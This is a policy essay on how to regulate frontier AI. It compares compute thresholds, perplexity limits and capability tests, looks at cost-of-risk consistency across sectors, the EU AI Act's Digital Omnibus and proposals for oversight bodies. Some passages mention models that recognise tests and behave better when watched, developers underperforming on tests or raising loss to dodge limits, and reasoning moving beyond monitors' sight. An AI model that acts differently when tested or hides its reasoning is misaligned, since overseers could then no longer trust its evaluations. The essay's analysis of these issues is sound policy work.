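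Defenders such as Heim and Koessler wanted to use training compute only as a first filter. Hooker's example does not refute their argument, because it compares models from different years. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute are still generally more capable. But a first filter has to catch the leading models of its own time and, judging by McCandlish's disclosure, a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some of them. The defenders' argument therefore holds only if the threshold is lower.

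Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the rule would reach smaller firms and independent developers, who would find the expense harder to absorb than rich laboratories would. The article puts leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

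Four days later, McCandlish's post undermined that comparison. If some frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is within a factor of ten of their training compute.

Sacks's point about cost is stronger. An H100 chip running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about seven million hours to do 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that run would cost about $17 million, which many start-ups could raise. If complying with the law cost a fixed $1 million, it would add about 6% to the cost of a run at the lower threshold of 10^25, but only 0.6% to the cost of a run of 10^26.

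The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to large developers, as Anthropic's does. Legislators could lower SB 53's compute threshold while keeping its revenue test for the heaviest duties. The duties also don't have to be severe. In *AI #173*, Thezvi reviewed the policy frameworks Anthropic published in June and described the obligations on developers as not ambitious. Sacks could fairly reply that such limits tend to erode, and that a company valued at more than a trillion dollars gains when its smaller rivals have to hire lawyers. Still, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would bring many of its own models under the law.

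A lower threshold would also catch models that raise little concern, such as Llama 3.1 405B. California, unlike the EU, has no procedure for exempting such models, and lowering its threshold would be much more acceptable if the state added one. A single cut would also be a temporary fix, because if efficiency triples each year, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only about two years of efficiency gains.

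### Should the line rise or fall?

Legislators could avoid repeated votes by making the threshold change on a schedule, but they would first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to catch models with a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. Suppose efficiency triples each year and the largest runs grow fourfold, as they did in 2024. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 3.7 × 10^24 for the first purpose and 6.4 × 10^27 for the second, more than 1,700 times higher.

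American export controls on powerful computers show how a threshold that rises over time works in practice. In 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary business machines soon passed it, and by 2002 officials had raised the limit to 190,000 million. In 2006 they replaced the measure, partly because buyers could connect cheap machines into a cluster that matched a controlled one. Repeatedly raising the limit kept office equipment out of the rules, but it did not help once raw speed no longer distinguished the machines that mattered.

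Hooker suggested setting the compute threshold at a percentile of recent models, so that it would move automatically with the industry. This would spare old models and small developers. But it would also release a model from oversight once enough larger ones appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before. The proposal also assumes that the largest models are the most capable, which is now in doubt.

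A threshold that falls over time deals better with dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, but it covers more developers every year. At the chip rental price assumed above, a training run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP costs a little over $6 million. Officials would also need a yearly estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and the developers they regulate hold the best data. A company that wanted a higher threshold could keep its largest efficiency gains secret.

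### Testing what a model can do

Officials could instead measure the abilities they care about, as the US government does in its classified test of hacking skills. A direct test would identify a small but dangerous model without flagging a large, harmless one. It costs much more than a FLOP count, because somebody has to build hard tasks, run the model on them many times and find people to do the same tasks for comparison. It also comes much later, because the full test can't be run until the model exists.

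The results are also imprecise. METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so the evaluators could not tell how much further its ability went. If a law had applied to models above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR staff, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

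Kaplan thinks a combined capability score is fairly hard to manipulate, because a company that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie, and an auditor can catch a lie. That is true of scores on a finished product, but a developer can also get a low score by testing carelessly, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time, and customers would never notice. Independent testers would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In Anthropic's own audit of four recent models, Fable 5.2 scored highest for this kind of awareness.

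### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on 22 November 2026. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Take a text of T tokens that the model has not seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

L is the log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e^L, and lower values mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on test text from OpenAI's own code, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had one of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the two models assigned the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37% and 47%, respectively.

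Pachocki argues that new abilities mainly emerge as this number falls, though nobody can predict which ones. He expects another set between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability would be roughly one half. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. These commitments would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same number as a legal threshold.

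Perplexity reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a FLOP count doesn't capture. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called it much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can measure perplexity with little compute and forecast it before a run finishes. They would know the result before the reinforcement learning that turns the raw model into a capable agent.

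Reinforcement learning is also the measure's biggest weakness, as Pachocki concedes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. Its o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A high loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

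Loss is also difficult to compare across companies. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but each company uses its own test text and units, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. A regulator could test every model on the same secret text and measure loss per character, since developers divide text into tokens differently. Even then, a model trained mostly on code would do badly if the test text came from novels, though it would be no less able to hack.

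Kaplan's most practical objection is that a developer could easily raise its model's loss on purpose, and the finished product need not suffer. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, toward the end of pre-training, and this reduces the loss. A company could keep the loss higher by altering that final phase, training with a different objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of its training data. Customers pay for useful answers and have no reason to care about the loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers can also manipulate training compute to stay under a threshold, but a developer that trains with fewer operations must find another way to make its model capable.

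A cap on loss might even make models less safe, by pushing companies toward smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan offers some early evidence from four models that Anthropic put through the same later training and scored for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test, so it may have scored better partly because it behaved well when it recognised that it was being tested. Pachocki has the opposite worry, that stronger base models will do more of their reasoning where human monitors can't see it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but thinks better monitoring models can compensate.

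| Trigger | When the result is available | Cost of measuring it | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Before training | Almost nothing | Get more ability from data, distillation or longer reasoning |
| Moving compute threshold | Before training | Low, plus a yearly estimate of efficiency | Hide gains in efficiency |
| Capability test | Mostly after training | High | Test the model carelessly |
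| Perplexity limit | During or just after pre-training | Low within one company, high across companies | Change the end of pre-training or the test format |

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the results, including those for unreleased models. This combination would be harder to game than any single number, though a small developer could not afford much of it. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP could still serve as the first filter.

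### If the number fails, does the lever fail too?

Control over chips can remain effective even if a compute threshold becomes useless. Refusing to sell chips to a rival limits what it can do regardless of whether 10^26 operations is a sensible legal line. But greater efficiency makes hardware controls less effective at preventing secret training. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that once needed a frontier run of 10^26 operations would need only 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. A cluster of 758 H100s, the size at which the American rule on renting chips abroad begins, would take more than ten years to complete the first run but less than five months to complete the second.

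For this reason, backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on inspecting large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, lets developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than the proposal assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov is less alarmed, guessing that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that matching it with the methods developers discovered in 2026 would still take a third of that, or 10^26. Both views could be right at different times, since inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters every year.

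Chips still limit what people can do with a finished model. Even with better training methods, a group with a thousandth of a rival's computing power can run only about a thousandth as many copies at the same speed, so it cannot launch as many attacks or conduct as much research.

California's experts have suggested a rule based on what compute is used for. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could also cap the compute a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. The cap would apply however small each training run was, and it would target the activity that METR thinks is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration. But officials would have to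 decide what counts as automated research. When an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in training software, the company could call it automated research or ordinary office work, and the same chips could do both within a minute.

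## Can one policy make decisions consistent across sectors?

Supporters of a single AI policy often say it would make decisions consistent. "Consistent" can mean at least three things, and a government can achieve one without the others.

Consistency can mean that the same written rule applies in every sector. A law might require the makers of the triage tool, the lending system and the driver-assistance system to keep records and let a person override the machine. Consistency can also mean that every regulator interprets the rule in the same way. If the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, a medical regulator might insist on a clinical study while a financial regulator accepts a test on last year's loans. Britain's five principles apply in every sector, but nothing guarantees that regulators will interpret them the same way. Economists usually mean that every regulator makes companies spend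 the same amount to prevent the same harm.

A single law for all sectors is useful even if regulators don't interpret it the same way or put the same price on risk. The Observer argues that a company can build a compliance programme more easily around a fixed law, even a demanding one, than around an undefined boundary between sectors. Consistent interpretation is easiest where the problem is the same in every sector. In testimony to Canadian legislators published by openparliament.ca, the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt said that a general regulator makes sense for questions about how companies collect and reuse data, and a sector regulator for problems specific to one type of AI. Putting the same price on risk in every sector is much harder, and people have argued about it the longest.

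### Ten lives for the price of one

Suppose the vehicle regulator requires carmakers to add a backup sensor to their driver-assistance systems, which costs £10 million for each death averted. The medical-device regulator requires sellers of triage tools to do extra testing, which costs £1 million for each death averted, and it could require more testing at the same rate. If carmakers spent £10 million less on sensors and the sellers of triage tools spent £10 million more on testing, one more person would die on the road but ten fewer patients would die, so the country would save nine more lives for the same money.

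The gap would shrink as the money moved, because hospitals would use up the cheapest improvements first. Let C₁(x₁) be the cost of preventing x₁ deaths on the roads and C₂(x₂) the cost of preventing x₂ deaths in hospitals. The cheapest way to prevent a given total number of deaths satisfies:

C₁′(x₁) = C₂′(x₂)

C′ is the marginal cost, the cost of preventing one more death. The average cost can be misleading because a sector that has saved many lives cheaply may have only expensive improvements left.

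In practice, shifting spending from carmakers to hospitals would require the vehicle regulator to relax its rule and the medical regulator to tighten its own. If only the vehicle rule changed, one more person would die and no patient would be saved. Neither regulator can make both changes, which is why some reformers want a body with authority over them.

### How far apart the prices are

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and several co-authors compared the cost of each extra year of life from 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States, using published estimates adjusted to common definitions. They found that some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8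 million for controlling toxic substances, almost 150 times the figure for medicine.

Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, then studied 185 of the measures for which they had national data. According to Heinzerling's critical reply, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), they calculated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year for the same money, or the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less.

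Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, proposed a remedy for such differences in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Zubler's (1994) review of the book recounts his main examples. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste implied spending $4.2 billion to avert one death. At a waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million made the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children played.

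Breyer blamed three habits. Regulators try to eliminate the last bit of a risk within their own field, they choose which risks to address based on publicity, and different agencies place different values on a life and overlook the side effects of their rules. One sewage rule would have saved a life every five years but caused two extra cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged cities to burn the waste instead.

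He wanted a small central group of civil servants who had each worked in several agencies. They would compare risks across government and have the authority to change priorities. His model was the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major federal rules, but with more power, staff and scientific knowledge, and better protection from politics. Such a group could compare what a vehicle regulator demands of AI in cars with what a medical regulator demands of AI in hospitals.

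### Good and bad reasons for different prices

Heinzerling's most damaging criticism is that the follow-up study reallocated money that nobody was spending. Of the study's 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said that the study had treated just 20 of the 185 as wholly unimplemented. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 measures that the EPA had not put into effect as partly or fully in force, and treated their supposed cost as money that could be moved to better uses. Tengs answered that experts had told the researchers some companies used such controls anyway. Heinzerling doubts that many companies would voluntarily adopt such expensive measures.

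The individual estimates were shaky too. The original list gave two figures for controlling arsenic at glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. It counted deaths but not illnesses or damage to ecosystems. It also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted as about an eighth of a year (1/1.05⁴²). Discounting greatly reduces the estimated benefits of rules on toxic substances, which mostly prevent cancers that would appear decades later.

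Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, states the underlying claim more modestly, saying that moving resources from less to more cost-effective measures would save additional lives for the same money. That principle still holds after the criticism, but the figure of 60,200 lives is not a sound estimate of what better regulation could achieve. But the rules that agencies did issue also vary in cost. In a table the U.S. government published with its 2003 budget, forklift driver training saved more than it cost, while reflectors on heavy lorries cost $69,000 per life-year.

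Even a single agency with a single standard may not know what dollar value it is placing on a life. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a dollar value on reducing exposure to radiation. Depending on the assumptions, that standard implied a value of $4 million to $100 million per life. Estimates for advanced AI would be even less certain, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen.

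Different prices can also reflect what people want. *Reinventing the Regulatory State* (Pildes and Sunstein, 1995) argues that informed citizens reasonably care whether people chose a risk, whether it falls unfairly on one group, whether they especially dread it and whether the damage is irreversible. For example, a regulator could sensibly spend more to protect a cyclist than a driver who chose to switch on driver assistance, because the cyclist didn't choose the risk. Pildes and Sunstein suggest giving such differences numerical weights, adjusting the result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, or involving citizens directly. Zubler notes that economics doesn't require a single value for every life, since people demand more money to accept some risks than others. But none of these reasons comes close to explaining a gap between $100,000 and $4.2 billion.

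Legislators have also told agencies to pursue different aims. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out an EPA ban on asbestos products under a different statute, partly because the judges disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. A central office cannot make those two decisions consistent, because only Congress can change the statutes.

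Critics objected to giving a few experts so much influence. At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that Congress and the public could scrutinise a small number of published policy choices more easily than many scattered ones. Williams, in another review of the book, complains that Breyer almost completely neglects interest groups, and a powerful central body would certainly attract them.

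OIRA's record is mixed. Pildes and Sunstein recount complaints from the 1980s that the office was secretive, slow and short of experts. In 1986 a court found that OIRA had delayed EPA rules that had legal deadlines by an average of 91 days, although another account from the time put the average for all its reviews at 16 days. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham (2020) draws on his years as head of OIRA to argue that cost-benefit analysis has often protected or advanced life-saving rules, despite its reputation for blocking regulation.

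Harms are harder to compare across sectors for AI than in most of Breyer's examples, which concerned deaths. A central body might bring the cost of averting a death in cars closer to the cost in hospitals. But the bank's lending system may instead refuse a mortgage to someone who would have repaid it, or treat women worse than men, and there is no agreed way to weigh a refused mortgage against a missed heart attack.

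### Why a carbon price works

A government can sometimes set a common price without a body of experts. Carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm to the climate whether it came from a power station or a cement works. Officials can therefore charge everyone the same amount per tonne without asking why it was emitted.

Suppose a power company can avoid emissions for £20 a tonne and a cement maker can avoid them for £120. If the government orders each to cut 1,000 tonnes, the total cost is £140,000. If it instead charges £50 for each tonne emitted, it is cheaper for the power company to cut and for the cement maker to pay. As long as the power company can cut 2,000 tonnes at £20 each, the same total reduction costs £40,000.

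For real companies, each extra tonne costs more to cut than the last, so each company keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost £50. Marginal costs are then equal in every sector, as the formula for roads and hospitals requires, without any official needing to know a company's costs. A cap works similarly, except that the government issues a fixed number of tradable permits and their market price replaces the charge.

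All of this depends on each unit doing the same harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of water, which data centres use for cooling. A gallon taken from a dry region does more harm than one from a wet region, so a uniform tax on water charges too little in the dry region and too much in the wet one.

### Would a charge on compute do the same?

Compute resembles carbon in some ways, since every sector's AI uses compute and officials can measure it in FLOP or chip-hours. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several ways to penalise inefficient AI, including taxes on the FLOP each company uses, on data centres' electricity and on the tokens companies sell to users.

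The comparison with carbon is reasonable for the cost of electricity. More computation generally needs more power, and a data centre's neighbours can end up paying for new power lines. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The choice of what to tax still matters. A tax on tokens does not cover the training of new models. A tax on rented compute does, but a large company can avoid it by building its own data centre. A tax on electricity and water is harder to avoid within a country, but it also falls on computing unrelated to AI, and companies can move abroad to avoid it.

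The comparison fails for safety. Suppose a cinema chain and a biology company each use a million chip-hours a year. The chain's system recommends films and has an expected harm of £1,000. The biology company's system designs new proteins without proper safeguards and has an expected harm of £999,000. To recover the total of £1 million, the government would have to charge 50p a chip-hour, or £500,000 for each company. The cinema chain would pay 500 times its expected harm, and the biology company would pay about half of its own.

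The charge would also lead companies to give up the chip-hours worth least to them, which need not be the dangerous ones. A developer could halve its bill by finding a training method that is twice as efficient, and the resulting model might be just as good at hacking. This would save electricity as intended, but it would not address concerns about what the model can do.

A cap with tradable permits has the same weakness, because every operation would have the same price regardless of how much risk it added. If a government allowed 10^27 FLOP of training a year, developers could use the permits for ten models of 10^26 FLOP or a single model of 10^27. The permits would go to whoever could pay most, probably the richest frontier developers.

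Officials could try to fix the charge by setting higher rates for riskier uses. They would then need to estimate the risk from an hour of protein design, an hour of medical triage and an hour of film recommendations. Sector regulators and safety institutes would have to make the judgments that a single price was supposed to make unnecessary. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety tests, but warn that companies could learn to pass the tests while changing little else.

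They also think some harms should have no price. A tax on discriminatory lending would imply that a bank may discriminate as long as it pays. Tax revenue would also do little to make up for an irreversible disaster.

A small compute tax could still pay for regulators, a more modest aim that doesn't require the rate to match the harm. Faivre and Cen note that the 2026 US budget provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. A tax of one cent an hour on a million chips running all year would raise about $88 million. Tax bills can also pass the US Senate by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Legislators would have to reserve the money for oversight, since it could otherwise be spent on anything.

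### What a compute rule can hold constant

A compute threshold is less ambitious than a compute charge, but it produces one kind of consistency across sectors. A model's training compute is the same whether a hospital or a bank uses it, so under a given law the model is on the same side of the threshold in every sector. The medical and financial regulators therefore cannot disagree about whether its developer has extra duties. The developer can write one set of safety documents, and both regulators can start from the same evidence about the model's faults. This consistency does not extend across jurisdictions, because the EU and California set different thresholds.

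The threshold cannot determine how much risk to accept. Suppose the triage tool and the lending system run on the same model, and the makers of each can choose between two settings. For every thousand patients, the triage tool's cautious setting misses one heart attack and sends 200 healthy people to the front of the queue, while its relaxed setting misses four and sends 50. Many doctors would accept 150 more false alarms to catch three more heart attacks.

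Now suppose the two settings produce the same numbers for every thousand loan applications. With the cautious setting, the bank approves one borrower who will default and rejects 200 who would have repaid. With the relaxed setting, it approves four who will default and rejects 50 who would have repaid. Rejecting 150 more creditworthy people to avoid three more bad loans would be hard to defend. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help in choosing between the settings. A rule that required the cautious setting in both cases would be worded consistently but would give the bank the wrong setting.

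### The EU's common text

The high-risk provisions in the EU's AI Act are the most ambitious attempt to write one set of rules for many sectors. They are separate from the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, give clear instructions, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The same requirements would apply to the lending system and the triage tool.

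The Act does not set a common limit on risk across sectors. It requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and the accuracy to be "appropriate", but does not specify how many missed heart attacks or wrongly refused loans that allows. Technical standards are supposed to turn these words into tests that a company can run, so that they are interpreted consistently.

The Act is a horizontal law, but it was partly sectoral from the start, and the three imaginary products also come under it in different ways. Lending is on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, in Annex III. Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, a list of existing product laws that apply alongside the Act, so the maker of the triage tool would have to satisfy both. Cars are in Section B, where the Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the sector's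 own rules.

The triage tool is a complicated case because it can be high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III, which separately lists systems that prioritise emergency patients.

Manufacturers already subject to product law complained that the Act overlapped with it. They already had to assess risks, test products and keep records, and they feared having to do it all again. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. It also states that companies may fold the Act's checks into their existing risk and quality systems. Yet it acknowledges that the Act might overlap with the rules on machinery, and that compliance had been more burdensome than expected.

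### The Digital Omnibus delays and divides the rules

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June 2026. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III uses were due to begin.

| AI system | Original start of high-risk duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
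| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028, under machinery law |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time. This is weak evidence against horizontal law itself, since a sectoral law with no standards or staff would also have been late. But a law that covers so many products needs many standards and authorities before any of it works, which makes delay more likely.

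The delay also creates an inconsistency. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If the bank starts using its lending system in November 2027 and a rival introduces a similar one in January 2028, only the rival has to comply at once. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The triage tool has a different problem, because its two classifications have start dates eight months apart. Under the Omnibus, its maker should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but may have to be ready by the earlier date.

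One advantage of a common text is that legislators can write a rule once for banks, hospitals and employers. For example, an Omnibus amendment lets companies in any sector use specially protected data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when nothing else, including artificial data, would work. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Separate sector regulators could not have created this exception, because it changes the conditions under which data protection law allows such use.

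Legislators took the opposite approach to machinery. The Omnibus moves it from Section A to Section B and calls this a "sectoral approach". The change seems to have come during the negotiations, since the title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) does not mention the machinery regulation that the final law amends. Industrial robot makers will now find their AI requirements in machinery law. The Commission must write those requirements by August 2028 and keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. If it succeeds, robot makers will have one set of rules to follow instead of two.

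The Commission can now limit specific duties under the Act for other products in Section A where product law already gives equal or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must decide by 2 August 2027 which duties and products qualify. Paperwork duties should be manageable, since officials can compare two lists of required documents line by line. It will be much harder to decide whether a clinical evaluation of the triage tool protects patients as well as the Act's data and accuracy requirements do. The European Union has given the Commission no common unit for measuring protection, so officials will have to judge one product at a time, with help from sector experts.

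## Who should oversee the models that no sector regulator covers?

The European Union has made its AI Office responsible for overseeing frontier models. The United States and Britain have not given any body that responsibility, though there are plenty of candidates. Five questions help compare the candidates. What can the body legally require developers to do? Does it have staff who understand the models? How independent is it of the companies? How soon could it start, and how fast could it then act? How would it work with the regulators that already oversee hospitals and banks?

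Even the heads of the biggest AI companies want someone to oversee the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the government should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the outset. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body that begins with voluntary reviews.

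### A new public agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a much broader agency than Amodei does. Besides enforcing rules on safety testing and transparency, it would promote competition and protect data from surveillance and theft. They want a broad mandate because, in their view, Congress has let regulatory debt build up across the technology industry.

A new AI agency could have the strongest powers of any candidate. Congress could let it write binding rules, inspect developers and fine them, and it would not depend on the companies for money. But creating it would take years. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took until July 2010 to create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened a year later. An AI agency would also have to recruit researchers whom the developers pay far more than a government normally can.

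The broad remit makes both problems worse. The Federal Trade Commission already deals with competition and privacy, so Congress would have to divide or move that work before the new agency could start testing models. A narrow agency for frontier developers would be easier to set up, but it would not address Ramzanali and Lenhart's wider complaint.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by its member firms, that polices American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

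In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar body to test frontier models. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent researchers and a lot of compute. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. This capability threshold would exempt start-ups and academics whose models score lower. The body might update its tests every quarter and would eventually write its own, which developers could not see in advance.

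Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The oversight body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

The plan quickly won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In a July interview with Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but it was still a proposal in early December.

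Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it has the backing of the SEC and nearly a century of securities law. AI has no equivalent of either. FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed as well as standards that brokers chose for themselves, and courts have tolerated its power because a public agency supervises it. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's support.

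This objection does not rule out Hassabis's voluntary stage, which needs no statute, but it is very hard to answer for the compulsory stage. If a private body barred a model from the American market without an act of Congress, or an agency to review its decisions, it would probably lose the first time a developer sued.

The other worry is that companies would fund their own evaluators. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but compare this funding arrangement to banks paying agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but even that may not be enough if the public members' interests shift over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore separate the tasks. Only funders outside the industry would pay for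 the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent research institutions and non-profits would carry out the evaluations.

They also want companies to commit to several years of funding and access together, so that none can quietly withdraw either. The access would extend to models that a developer uses only internally. This matters because a review 30 days before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face hack, which happened during testing. A body with this much access would be a prime target for spies, more so than FINRA has ever been.

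### Regulating the company

Hassabis would select models by their benchmark scores, and the state laws select them by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would select companies instead. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could count only spending on compute, or use revenue, as California does for its heaviest duties.

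Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to revise a trigger based on the company less often. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their trigger also avoids arguments about whether synthetic data or a failed training run belongs in a compute total. This part of their case looks stronger now than when they made it, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to be below 10^26 FLOP.

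They also point to dangers that no rule about a single model would catch. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a very capable agent that knows little about pathogens and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Each could be fairly harmless alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Banking law often regulates the firm for a similar reason. Poor management can quickly make a sound financial product risky, whereas a medicine that has already left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous when its manufacturer is badly run.

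Reporting would be simpler too. A law that requires a report on each "new" model has to define how much a developer can alter a model before it counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running, and disclose especially risky decisions between reports. They leave open how strict the duties should be, which could range from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

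A company might try to split its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few firms at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

The developers that the trigger would miss are much harder to deal with. At the chip rent assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million. A company could reach California's compute threshold while spending less than a fifth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure on chips. Next year's methods may let it match today's frontier models for much less. A spending test would also miss a group that adapts a published model or runs stolen weights.

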